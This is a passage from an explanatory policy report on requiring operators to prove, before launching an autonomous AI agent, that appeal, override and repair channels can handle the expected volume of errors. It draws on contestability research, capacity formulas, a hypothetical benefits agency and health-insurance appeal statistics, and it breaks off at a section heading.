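# Proving that contested decisions can be handled before an autonomous AI agent is deployed

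## What it means to require proof of appeal and repair capacity before launch

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in steps, such as denying a claim or issuing a refund, without a person approving each one. Companies and public agencies now use agents for tasks where a mistake affects people outside the organisation, such as claimants, patients or travellers. Some of those people will challenge the result, and somebody then has to review the case and repair whatever went wrong.

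Some people argue that an operator should not be allowed to launch an agent, or expand its use, until evidence shows that three channels can handle the expected volume of errors: recourse, override and remediation. Recourse is the route by which an affected person gets a decision reviewed and changed. An affected person is anyone who bears the result of an agent's action, whether or not they use or chose the agent. Override means that a person stops, changes or reverses the agent's action, before or soon after it takes effect. Remediation is the repair of a wrong decision's effects, by reversal, repayment, compensation or correction of records. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) defines remediation for agents similarly and adds that the remedy should restore the affected parties and return the system to its expected condition.

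"Recourse" has a second meaning in machine learning, where it refers to the steps a person can take to get a different result, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who seek this kind of recourse, who accept the decision as correct, from people who contest a decision, who think it is wrong. The proposal concerns the second group.

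"Expected" means that the operator must forecast before launch how many errors and challenges will come. "Absorb" means that the channels clear the work about as fast as it arrives. A promise to hire reviewers later does not count as "evidence". "Expand" covers raising the volume, adding a type of decision or giving the agent more authority, so the operator must meet the condition again each time it does any of these. The proposal does not require the agent to be free of errors or a person to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such approval as impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions.

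Much of the reasoning goes back to Green (2021). In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green objected that a legal duty of human oversight lets an agency adopt a poor algorithm and then blame the clerk who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require the agency, before adoption, to justify the algorithm in a written report, support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence, and submit the report for public review. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, the product of a January 2024 workshop, recommended that agencies use real-world examples to stress test the features for challenging a decision before field deployment. The Singapore document has something close to the clause on expansion, since it would have developers relax approval requirements only after an agent has demonstrated its reliability. The capacity proposal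 adds that the evidence must cover the number of cases as well as the quality of the handling.

### Why agents need more than advisory tools do

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop. The underlying model plans how to make progress on the task, the surrounding software carries out an action with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next cycle. In a benefits office, an agent might retrieve an applicant's wage record in one cycle, compare it with the application in the next, and send a refusal letter and stop a payment in a third. An advisory tool would stop after showing a caseworker a score.

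The first difference between an agent and a system that only makes recommendations is that an agent changes things in the world. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a coding agent that edits files and a service agent that changes a booking. A bad recommendation does no harm if the caseworker ignores it, but a wrongly cancelled ticket stays cancelled until somebody acts. If the fare was nonrefundable, undoing the cancellation may be impossible, leaving compensation as the only remedy.

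Agents also act in volume. With an advisory tool, the caseworker's pace limits the number of wrong decisions in a week. An agent removes that limit, but the appeals office stays the same size. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when the people overseeing agents start to trust the output too much, tire of repeated approval requests, and review by reflex. This can go on for a long time before any particular failure gets through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a fleet of agents can produce more code without adding people who have the authority to accept it.

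The person harmed is often someone who never gave the agent an instruction, such as a passenger whose booking is cancelled by a travel-booking agent. Shi and DiFranzo observe that such a person may receive no notice or reference number for the action, and so cannot find the process for disputing it. They checked 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, for evidence of controls. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its activity records, but only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before consequential actions, 2 a means of recovery, and 1 a way for people to contest an action. That last document discussed contestable AI in general, not a running agent. One person did the main coding, and many of the papers had other purposes, so the counts don't show how many operators have such controls in private. They do suggest that an outsider can seldom confirm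 from the public record that an appeal channel exists, let alone how many cases it can handle, so it is fair to ask the operator for proof.

### Existence, function and capacity

People who agree that "there must be an appeal" may mean different things: that a channel exists, that it works for one case, or that it works at the expected volume.

US rules on fire exits, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exit Routes and Emergency Planning*, set separate requirements for whether exits exist, whether they work and how many people they can handle. A workplace must normally have at least two exit routes. Employees must be able to open the exit door from the inside without keys, tools or special knowledge. The routes must also support the maximum permitted number of occupants on each floor. Opening the door once shows that the exit exists and works, but not whether four hundred people could leave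 through it at once. The rules also require that an exit route's capacity not decrease in the direction of travel. An appeals system can easily break the equivalent rule, for instance when an online form accepts thousands of challenges but the panel that receives them can hear only fifty.

The published tests for AI systems are mostly at the first two levels. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, would have buyers verify during procurement that a patient or clinician can stop the agent's output from taking clinical effect without human review. This is a strict test of existence, because failing it rules out deployment however accurate the agent is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds a test of function. An affected person should be able to see how to challenge a decision, obtain a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive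 an explanation and a remedy. A single well-handled appeal could meet nearly all of these requirements, though whether reconsideration is prompt already depends on how many other people are waiting. Function is also harder to establish than it looks. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) count override among the mechanisms of human oversight but warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

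*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes a necessary condition for sufficient review capacity as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need accountable review in a period, L is the reviewer time one item needs at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, either the queue grows or reviewers spend less than L on each item, and the institution may not notice the shorter reviews. C measures effective reviewer time, which fatigue can reduce below the hours on the rota.

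The Kansas Department of Labor ran short of capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), calls to its service centre rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day almost overnight, and a system that dated from the 1970s nearly collapsed. The system also had functional problems, since it was available only 65% of the time. But each call took 30 to 40 minutes to resolve, so no plausible repair to the phone line would have let the centre handle a hundred times as many calls.

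### How a gate differs from monitoring and liability

A deployment gate is a condition that an operator must satisfy, with evidence, before a system goes live or expands. For example, the fire rules bar employees from occupying any part of a workplace during new construction until the exits for that part are ready. An operator can impose a gate on itself, a buyer can write one into a contract, and a regulator can make one compulsory.

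Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, built a working gate for agents at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Their method assesses the agent and its human reviewers as one system. The evaluator first defines success for a given kind of work and runs the agent on representative cases. A search then finds the rule for sending cases to a human that needs the least review while still reaching a chosen reliability target. The evaluator freezes that rule and tests it on cases held back from the search, and the agent qualifies only if the results support the target statistically. On 750 audits of hospital records, two models had nearly the same accuracy when they worked alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. But to qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

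The method covers only part of what the proposal asks for. It assumes that the human review succeeds, and it deals with checks inside the operator's own workflow, so the calculation leaves out appeals from affected people.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define monitoring as any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation. They consider it necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and because an AI model may behave differently when given the same input twice. Monitoring can therefore find errors that no gate before launch would have found, but only after the letters have gone out. NIST's voluntary playbook, *Manage*, calls for a decision on whether deployment should proceed, but it lists "appeal and override" under the plans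 for monitoring afterwards and sets no test of how many appeals the operator can handle.

A deployment needs both a gate and monitoring, at least if expansion is to depend on evidence from the smaller launch. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, common mistakes in running agents include treating validation as a one-time gate and setting up checkpoints without stating what it takes to pass them.

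Liability, by contrast, follows from harm or a breach of duty. An operator can be liable for the decision to launch itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites a data protection case in which deploying an AI system without technical restrictions breached the operator's duty and created the circumstances for the harm. The prospect of such a ruling gives an operator a reason to build appeal and repair channels early, but it does not oblige the operator to show beforehand that they have enough capacity. A claimant who misses a rent payment also gets little help from a judgment two years later.

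### The main reasons for and against

One reason to require proof before launch is that an agent can produce errors at full volume from its first week, while an operator needs months to recruit and train reviewers. An operator that starts building this capacity after launch will have it too late. A right to appeal without the staff to honour it may also do its own damage, because people learn from it that process, in the words of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, "is a performance".

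Another argument for requiring proof before launch is that the operator should be responsible for preparing for errors, because it can still avoid them and it chooses the agent, the volume and the launch date without the affected person having a say. The requirement also moves accountability from front-line staff to the heads of the institution, as Green intended.

The most obvious objection is cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it operates autonomously. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). His remark also supports requiring proof before launch, because an agency with nobody to check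 an agent's work probably has nobody to hear appeals against it either.

Others doubt that the proof is possible. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a flexible agent in advance, so a forecast of contested decisions will also be incomplete. Reid and colleagues add that risk assessors already refuse to approve agents whose behaviour they cannot characterise, so many agents never leave the experimental phase. A stricter requirement could block useful systems as well as harmful ones.

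A third objection, from critics of automation, is that the capacity to hear appeals does not make a decision system just. Green warned that better oversight can lend legitimacy to an algorithm that no agency should use. Appeal and repair capacity also helps little when an action is irreversible, because a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

### An invented benefits agent

In a hypothetical example, a public agency wants to launch an AI agent that would make 20,000 benefits decisions a week. Of these, 6,000 (30%) would be adverse, meaning that the agent refuses, cuts or ends a payment, and 14,000 would be favourable. For each percentage point of error among the adverse decisions, 60 people a week would lose money they should have received.

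Not all real agencies have gone this far. In July 2026, officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs insisted that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Kansas already uses machines to decide some labour claims and reserves its staff for cases that require human judgment. The invented agent is at the far end of that range, since no person is involved between the application and the letter.

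In this invented agency, recourse would let a claimant have a refusal reconsidered by someone who can change it. Override would let a supervisor halt a faulty batch before the payments stop. Remediation would pay the missed weeks and correct the claimant's record, including any false entry that might count against the next application. Wrong approvals would also need repair, because the agency may later ask people to return money they have already spent. All of this work would begin in the first week, and the claimants with the strongest cases might not know how to start it.

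## What a usable route of challenge must contain

A contest is a formal challenge by an affected person to a decision, whether the operator calls it an appeal, a complaint or a request for review. A decision system is contestable if affected people can make such a challenge and have the outcome properly reconsidered. Much of the research on contestability predates AI agents. Legal scholars began with the benefits software of the 2000s, and design researchers took up the subject later. An operator planning an appeal channel therefore has a fair amount of research to draw on, but much less of it covers how many people the channel can serve.

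### Where the idea comes from

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined automated systems in American public administration, including CBMS, which decided eligibility for benefits in Colorado. US law traditionally gives people notice and a hearing when they face a decision about their own circumstances, and gives the public a chance to comment before an agency adopts a general rule. Citron argued that automated systems bypass both protections, because programmers change rules when they translate them into code and nobody outside can see the change. The programmers of CBMS altered more than 900 rules.

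In Citron's example, a sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food stamp allotment, but CBMS does not. She can't tell whether the caseworker misrecorded the stay with her sister or the code excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The caseworker also had to enter whether she was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy, and the answer may have affected the result. Correcting her file is enough if the caseworker made a mistake, but if the code is wrong, so are the decisions about everyone else in her position, and an appeals office that can only correct files will never find the fault.

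American proposals for regulating AI came to favour audits and impact assessments of whole systems. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that individuals should also have a right to contest particular decisions. They classified such rights along two axes: from rules, whose content the law fixes in advance, to standards, whose content somebody interprets afterwards; and from rights that concern only procedure to rights that also bear on the outcome. An operator can test a fixed rule, such as a duty to answer within 30 days, more easily before launch than a duty to provide "effective" review. But if the right is purely procedural, a reviewer could answer every appeal on time without ever having to change a decision.

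*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what people expect of contestability by analysing 65 submissions on a proposed Australian AI ethics framework, which had contestability as one of its eight principles. The companies, universities, public bodies and individuals who wrote them agreed that contestability should protect individuals, but disagreed about what it is. Because they had chosen to respond, the study shows the range of opinion but cannot measure how common each view is. Its most practical result is that an operator has to decide what people may contest. In an article for Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, the same researchers ask whether this should include the data, an algorithm that worked as programmed, or the use of an algorithm at all. An operator that has not decided this cannot estimate its workload, because checking a wage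 record may take minutes, while a dispute over the use of the agent has to go to somebody senior.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) treats contestability as responsiveness to human intervention throughout a system's life, not only after a decision. Shi and DiFranzo accept this but point out that an operator can offer controls during use and a complaints channel afterwards without connecting either to the action that harmed somebody.

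### The parts of the route, in order

A working route of challenge has eight parts, which an affected person encounters in roughly this order: notice, reasons, a record, a way to file, a reviewer with authority to change the result, a deadline, a remedy, and feedback into the system.

Without notice, people learn of a decision only when it affects them. Citron cites a report on Los Angeles County, where over 70% of paternity findings were made by default and over 20% of those defaults involved innocent people. After such a judgment, a state can take money from a man's wages and revoke his driving licence. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), from the January 2024 workshop on contestability in government AI, also recommends that agencies notify the public before they adopt a system, so that people can challenge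 it before it affects large numbers. Shi and DiFranzo propose attaching an identifier to each action an agent takes, which people affected by an agent they never used could quote without access to the agent or the original instruction.

A person who has notice but no reasons doesn't know what to dispute. CBMS produced the words "Eligibility Denied" without indicating whether the problem was income, family relationship or living arrangements, so claimants did not know which documents to send. Sending more notices did not help. In six months of 2005, one Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

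A record of the decision lets somebody check the reasons the operator gives for it. CBMS and its Texan counterpart, TIERS, kept no history of how they had applied each eligibility criterion, although their designers could have included one. Caseworkers therefore could not find the error even when they wanted to. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce any decision when it is challenged, with the same inputs giving the same output. This is hard for an agent, because an AI model may respond differently to the same input. An operator would do better to save what the agent retrieved and did at the time than to rely on rerunning the case. The operator also shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may then be the one that justifies the action. They also warn against keeping everything, because full logs can expose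 private data that no dispute requires.

An operator can easily provide a way to file a challenge that is hard to use. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of them had difficulty. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got an answer. According to Landau and colleagues, people on low incomes face obstacles including paperwork, time away from work or caring duties, and a severe shortage of free legal help. If filing is too hard, errors go unchallenged, and an operator may take the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy.

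A reviewer needs the authority to change the result and some willingness to use it. Citron worried about automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer is right. US law disqualifies a hearing officer who has a personal connection to a case, but not one who trusts the software too much. Citron proposes requiring hearing officers to explain how far they relied on the computer's decision, and cites research in which this requirement reduced the bias. Too many cases can also make even a good reviewer less effective. The reviewer must also be able to consider factors outside the agent's own criteria. If the law grants a treatment for "medical necessity", Landau and colleagues would let the patient present relevant factors that the automated process left out. A reviewer who can only check whether the software followed its program will uphold every decision that a faulty program makes.

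Without a deadline, an operator can defeat a challenge by waiting. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and sorted the institutions' responses into six groups, including one for concession or delay and another for restricting the contest itself. The cases came from an incident database, the academic literature and the press, so they show how prominent public disputes unfold and may be a poor guide to ordinary appeals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for published timelines. Courts can treat delay as a legal wrong in itself. Citron cites a 1976 ruling that the waits in disability appeals had denied applicants due process.

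A successful challenge must lead to a remedy that lasts. Citron describes innocent travellers who were mistaken for suspects on the US "No Fly" list. Removal from the list helped them little because the government regularly updated it. Pi and colleagues found that successes were often partial or reversible, and advise people who contest AI systems to keep up the pressure after they win until the institution has made the change.

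Feedback from challenges protects people who haven't contested a decision. Without it, the operator corrects one claimant's case and the agent makes the same mistake in the next. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may reveal a flaw, and keep an "off-ramp", a practical way to stop using the system if it proves insufficiently contestable.

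### Which actions need the most procedure

Not every action by an agent deserves all of this. US courts have a test for how much procedure the government owes someone whose liberty or property it threatens, which comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how far the added procedure would reduce it
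- the public cost, including the cost of the procedure

Roughly, an added procedure is worth having when r × v > c, where r is the reduction in the chance of error, v is the harm an error does to the person, and c is the procedure's cost per case. Courts don't calculate this precisely, and the test binds governments, not companies, but anyone can use it to rank actions.

Reversibility counts as part of the private interest rather than as a separate factor in the test, because an error that the operator can fully undo harms the person less. In *Mathews*, the Court let the government stop disability payments before a hearing, partly because a claimant who won later would receive back pay. Citron notes that courts have required a hearing before Medicaid coverage ends. Back pay is little use to a patient who has already missed treatment. Shi and DiFranzo apply similar reasoning to agents, arguing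 that the harder an action is to repair, the more independent review it justifies beforehand.

The following examples are illustrative.

| Agent's action | Stakes | Can the operator undo it? | Procedure it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a routine appointment | Low | Yes | A complaint afterwards |
| Cancels a nonrefundable ticket | Moderate | No, but it can compensate | Confirmation by the traveller beforehand |
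| Cuts a weekly benefit | High | It can repay the money, but not prevent a missed rent payment | Notice and a chance to contest before payment stops |
| Deletes the only copy of a claimant's evidence | High | No | Approval by a member of staff beforehand |

Citron objects mainly that courts apply the test to one case at a time. Suppose a claimant at the invented benefits agency, which makes 6,000 adverse decisions a week, wants an expert to examine the software. The examination would cost $60,000, and a wrong refusal costs the claimant $500. Judged on that appeal alone, the examination costs 120 times what the claimant stands to lose. But if the expert finds a fault that adds one percentage point to the error rate, that fault costs 60 claimants a total of $30,000 every week, so the examination pays for itself in two weeks.

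This reasoning works for costs that an agency pays once. Citron contrasts it with *Goss v. Lopez*, a 1975 case about suspended schoolchildren, in which the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings because schools would have had to pay for one in every future suspension. A human reviewer's time is also a recurring cost, so the argument supports examining and repairing the software more strongly than hiring a large review staff. It also assumes that a correction carries over to later cases at almost no cost, which is true of a rule in code but less certain for an AI model.

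### Whether explanations give people grounds to contest

Counterfactual explanations, a common way of giving reasons for a model's decision, describe a small change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Researchers disagree about how much this helps someone who thinks the decision is wrong.

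*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* takes the more sceptical view and bases it on exact definitions. Let p(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x will repay, and suppose a bank's policy is to lend whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The bank does not know p and may not know x, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its files, x̃. The decision is "epistemically contestable" if p̂(x̃) and p(x) fall on opposite sides of τ, because the bank has then departed from its own policy. It is "normatively contestable" if it does not match what is actually true of the person, for example if the bank refuses someone who would have repaid.

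Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. This looks absurd and means the model is probably wrong about some similar cases, but her own result may still be on the right side of τ. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that give the bank reason, by its own standards, to reverse its decision: incorrect data that would change the result once corrected, a relevant fact that the model did not use and that outweighs the rest, and disagreement about the applicant among equally well-supported models.

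Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define a decision as contestable if the person receives enough information to support a demand that the operator revoke it. They agree that a single counterfactual explanation is a poor tool for finding errors in data or computation. Unlike the sceptics, they think the operator could improve it by letting people test their own hypothetical cases on the model a limited number of times.

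The two positions are closer than they look. If a claimant enters her correct wage and the refusal turns into an approval, the query has produced the evidence of incorrect data that the sceptics ask for. Queries that only reveal odd behaviour elsewhere in the model would still not be enough. Both arguments are theoretical and mainly concern models that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. In a benefits office, eligibility more often depends on facts that documents can settle, so wrong entries probably matter more than disagreement between models. The cheapest improvement may be to print the recorded wage, household size and dates in the refusal letter so that the claimant can check them. She would still have to find the error herself, as Huang and Grote observe of people who contest decisions.

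### Testing the route before field use

Participants in the 2024 workshop included officials, technology companies, academics and lawyers who challenge automated decisions for their clients. According to Lawfare, one participant with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it adopted an automated process for assessing need. The organisers concluded that contestability in advanced systems is difficult but possible, and that agencies should not use techniques that rule it out for decisions about individuals. They also recommended that procurement contracts require contestability as a core feature, and that contractors not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy.

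Landau and colleagues call for stress tests before field deployment, using pilots on real data in consultation with people from the communities the system will serve. One purpose is to find where developers and lay users misunderstand each other, for instance over the wording of a notice. Nobody in the pilot should end up worse off than under the old system, and the agency should test again after any non-trivial modification. Citron had proposed a related test of the system's decisions, in which independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases with known correct outcomes, including unusual ones, and the agency would run them before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changed.

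An operator needs both Citron's cases and the workshop's tests. Citron's cases can show that an agent wrongly refuses people who have stayed with relatives, but not whether such a person could understand the refusal letter and get the decision reversed. The workshop's tests cover the letter and the reversal, but its recommendations do not specify how many challenges the route should be tested with at once. The recommendations also rest on the judgement of experienced people, not on a comparison of agencies that ran such tests with agencies that did not.

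### What public documents on agents describe

The audit by Shi and DiFranzo found that only 1 of 63 documents clearly described contestability, while 40 clearly described an agent's tools. The coding rules partly explain the low count. To count as clear, a document had to describe a route by which a person could challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy. A feedback form with no documented review did not qualify. The single clear case was the work of Alfrink and colleagues. Another 28 documents described contestability partially, 31 were unclear, and 3 made its absence visible. The breakdown by document type implies that none of the 63 clearly described both a way to challenge an action and a way to undo it, although 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties.

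The sample limits what anyone can infer from these figures. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to code at least two functions, and left out general governance documents that did not discuss an agent or a way of deploying one. The audit could also miss appeal procedures that companies publish in support pages or terms of service. It relied on one main coder, which matters most for the large groups coded partial or unclear.

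### How far the research addresses volume

Citron noticed that automation can remove the people who might otherwise review its decisions. Texas expected its benefits system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, and Florida's Department of Children and Family Services reduced its workforce by 43% after automating. Citron did not ask how many reviewers an agency should keep. Kaminski and Urban come closer to that question. They sought to develop a theory of contestation for private decisions made "at speed and at scale", and drew on schemes that already process disputes in bulk, such as those for credit card charges and online copyright claims. But they focus on how to design the right to contest rather than the staff needed to support it.

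Landau and colleagues use the volume of challenges as a warning sign after deployment. They also list "out-of-control" contestability as a subject for research, citing AI bots that flood an agency with comments on a proposed rule. Claimants could use the same technology to write appeals. Several of the workshop's other proposals are intended to increase the number of challenges, because clearer notices and simpler forms bring in people who would otherwise have given up. An agency that improves the early parts of the route without adding reviewers may just replace difficult forms with long waits.

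Letting people contest decisions together can reduce the load. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. If a coding error has affected 5,000 claimants, a single group contest could establish the fault for all of them, although each might still need a separate calculation of what the agency owes. Group contests would be of little help with errors specific to one person's case, such as a misread payslip.

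Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Gailmard and colleagues on AI incident reporting systems that can keep up as reports accumulate, but an incident report does not entitle anyone to a new decision. The inequality in *Flow-by-Flow*, V × L ≤ C, is the most direct treatment of capacity in this literature. To apply it to appeals, an operator has to estimate V, the number of people who will contest a decision.

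## Forecasting how many decisions will be wrong and how many will be contested

People contest decisions that are wrong and also decisions that are right. They do so at different rates, so a forecast has to treat the two groups separately:

contests = (wrong adverse decisions × their contest rate) + (correct adverse decisions × their contest rate)

The contest rate is the share of decisions of a given kind that people contest. The invented benefits agency makes 6,000 adverse decisions a week. Suppose 5% of them are wrong, which gives 300 wrong refusals and 5,700 correct ones. If 40% of the wrongly refused claimants and 5% of the correctly refused claimants contest their decisions, the agency receives 120 + 285 = 405 contests a week.

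About 70% of these contests come from people the agent correctly refused. Even a perfect agent would generate 300 contests a week (5% of 6,000), so better accuracy can't remove the need for reviewers. Each extra percentage point of error adds about 21 contests a week, while each extra point in the contest rate for correct decisions adds 57. An operator that forecasts only the agent's accuracy will therefore miss the rate that affects the workload more.

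The formula leaves out wrong approvals, because a claimant who receives too much money has little reason to appeal. Those errors may later lead to demands for repayment, which are themselves adverse decisions.

### Wrong decisions that nobody contests

In the invented example, 180 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants never contest the decision. The operator can't find them from its overturn rate, the share of reviewed contests that change the original decision. If the reviewers always reach the right answer, they overturn 120 of the 405 contested decisions, or about 30%.

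Now suppose the agent is wrong twice as often, in 600 cases a week, but only 20% of the wrongly refused claimants contest, which again produces 120 contests. If 5.3% of the other 5,400 claimants contest, the total is again about 405 and the overturn rate is again 30%. The appeals office would see no difference between the two agents, although the second leaves 480 wrong refusals standing every week instead of 180.

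To tell them apart, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. In a sample of 400, a reviewer would expect to find about 13 wrong refusals from the first agent and 34 from the second. Before launch, the operator can run a similar check by having experienced staff decide a random sample of the pilot's cases without seeing the agent's answer.

### Why a benchmark score is a poor forecast of errors

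The error rate an operator takes from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with known answers, depends on whether a model has to be right once or consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

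An agent normally decides each claim once, so the single-try score is the right kind of number for forecasting total errors. The lower score matters for testing, because a model that handles a case correctly in the pilot may, after launch, get the same case wrong or fail on one that differs only in an irrelevant detail. The operator should therefore run each test case several times and vary details that should not affect the decision, such as the order of the documents.

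Small error rates also add up when a decision takes several steps. If an agent needs five steps, gets each one right 97% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will get about 86% of decisions completely right, assuming the mistakes are independent.

These percentages may not apply to a benefits office, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed and tested single exchanges, not agents using tools. Their results are more useful as a hint about which cases to test. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so an agency whose claimants send photographs of payslips should test those cases separately. Error rates can be far higher on professional work. In the hospital audits that Chatrath and colleagues used to build their gate, the better of the two models was wrong more than a quarter of the time when working alone.

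Even a good pilot can mislead if the mix of cases later changes. Suppose the invented agent is wrong in 3% of refusals to people with steady wages and 15% of refusals to people with irregular earnings. If irregular earners make up a sixth of those refused, the overall error rate is 5%. If growth in short-term work raises their share to a third, the same agent's error rate rises to 7%, or 420 wrong refusals a week.

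Errors can also come in bursts. If each of the 6,000 decisions had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the weekly number of errors would stay between about 266 and 334 in 95% of weeks. But an agent applies the same model, instructions and data sources to every claim, much as Colorado's CBMS applied the same faulty rules to everyone. If a new payslip format led the agent to wrongly refuse another 1,000 people a week, and 40% of them contested, the appeals office would receive 805 contests a week instead of 405. The average error rate from a pilot without such a burst would not predict this.

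### Contest and overturn rates in health insurance

American health insurers refuse very large numbers of requests and claims, and federal rules require some insurers to report what happens next. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the reported figures. The figures don't separate decisions made with AI from the rest, so they are a guide to how people respond to refusals but not to how often agents err.

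The fullest data are on prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare. Prior authorisation means that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reviewed on appeal.

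Appeals are much rarer in the plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million denied in-network claims and at least 262,982 appeals, or roughly 0.3% of denials. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed, although its own counts give 63%, so insurers overturned a little over a third. These claims were for care that patients had already received, and a provider can sometimes fix a rejected claim by filing a new one, which doesn't count as an appeal.

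The latest overturn rates are for 2025 and come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Decisions | Year | Contest rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | About 0.3% | 34% to 37% |
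| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | No required count | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | No required count | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | No required count | 43% |

The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage does not show a trend, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. The new reporting rules also don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

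The 80.7% does not measure the share of denials that were wrong. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, and a denial may have been reasonable when the insurer made it if the doctor had left out a document. Insurers' incentives also matter. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post-acute care* raises the possibility that insurers overturn denials before that review because a reversal by the reviewer would hurt their quality ratings. Insurers overturn fewer denials in the other two markets, which have no such automatic review.

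Contest rates vary widely even within one programme. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, KFF found rates from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In traditional Medicare, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport but only 1.5% of those for certain medical equipment. The equipment appeals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% for ambulance transport. An operator that used one average for both would forecast the wrong number of contests for each, and would probably assign the wrong reviewers.

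The invented agency's 6,000 adverse decisions would lead to about 19 contests a week at the marketplace rate, 690 at the Medicare Advantage average and nearly 1,200 at the CVS rate. Borrowing a contest rate from another sector is therefore close to guessing. The agency's own history of appeals for the same benefits and kinds of claimant is a much better starting point.

### Who does not appeal

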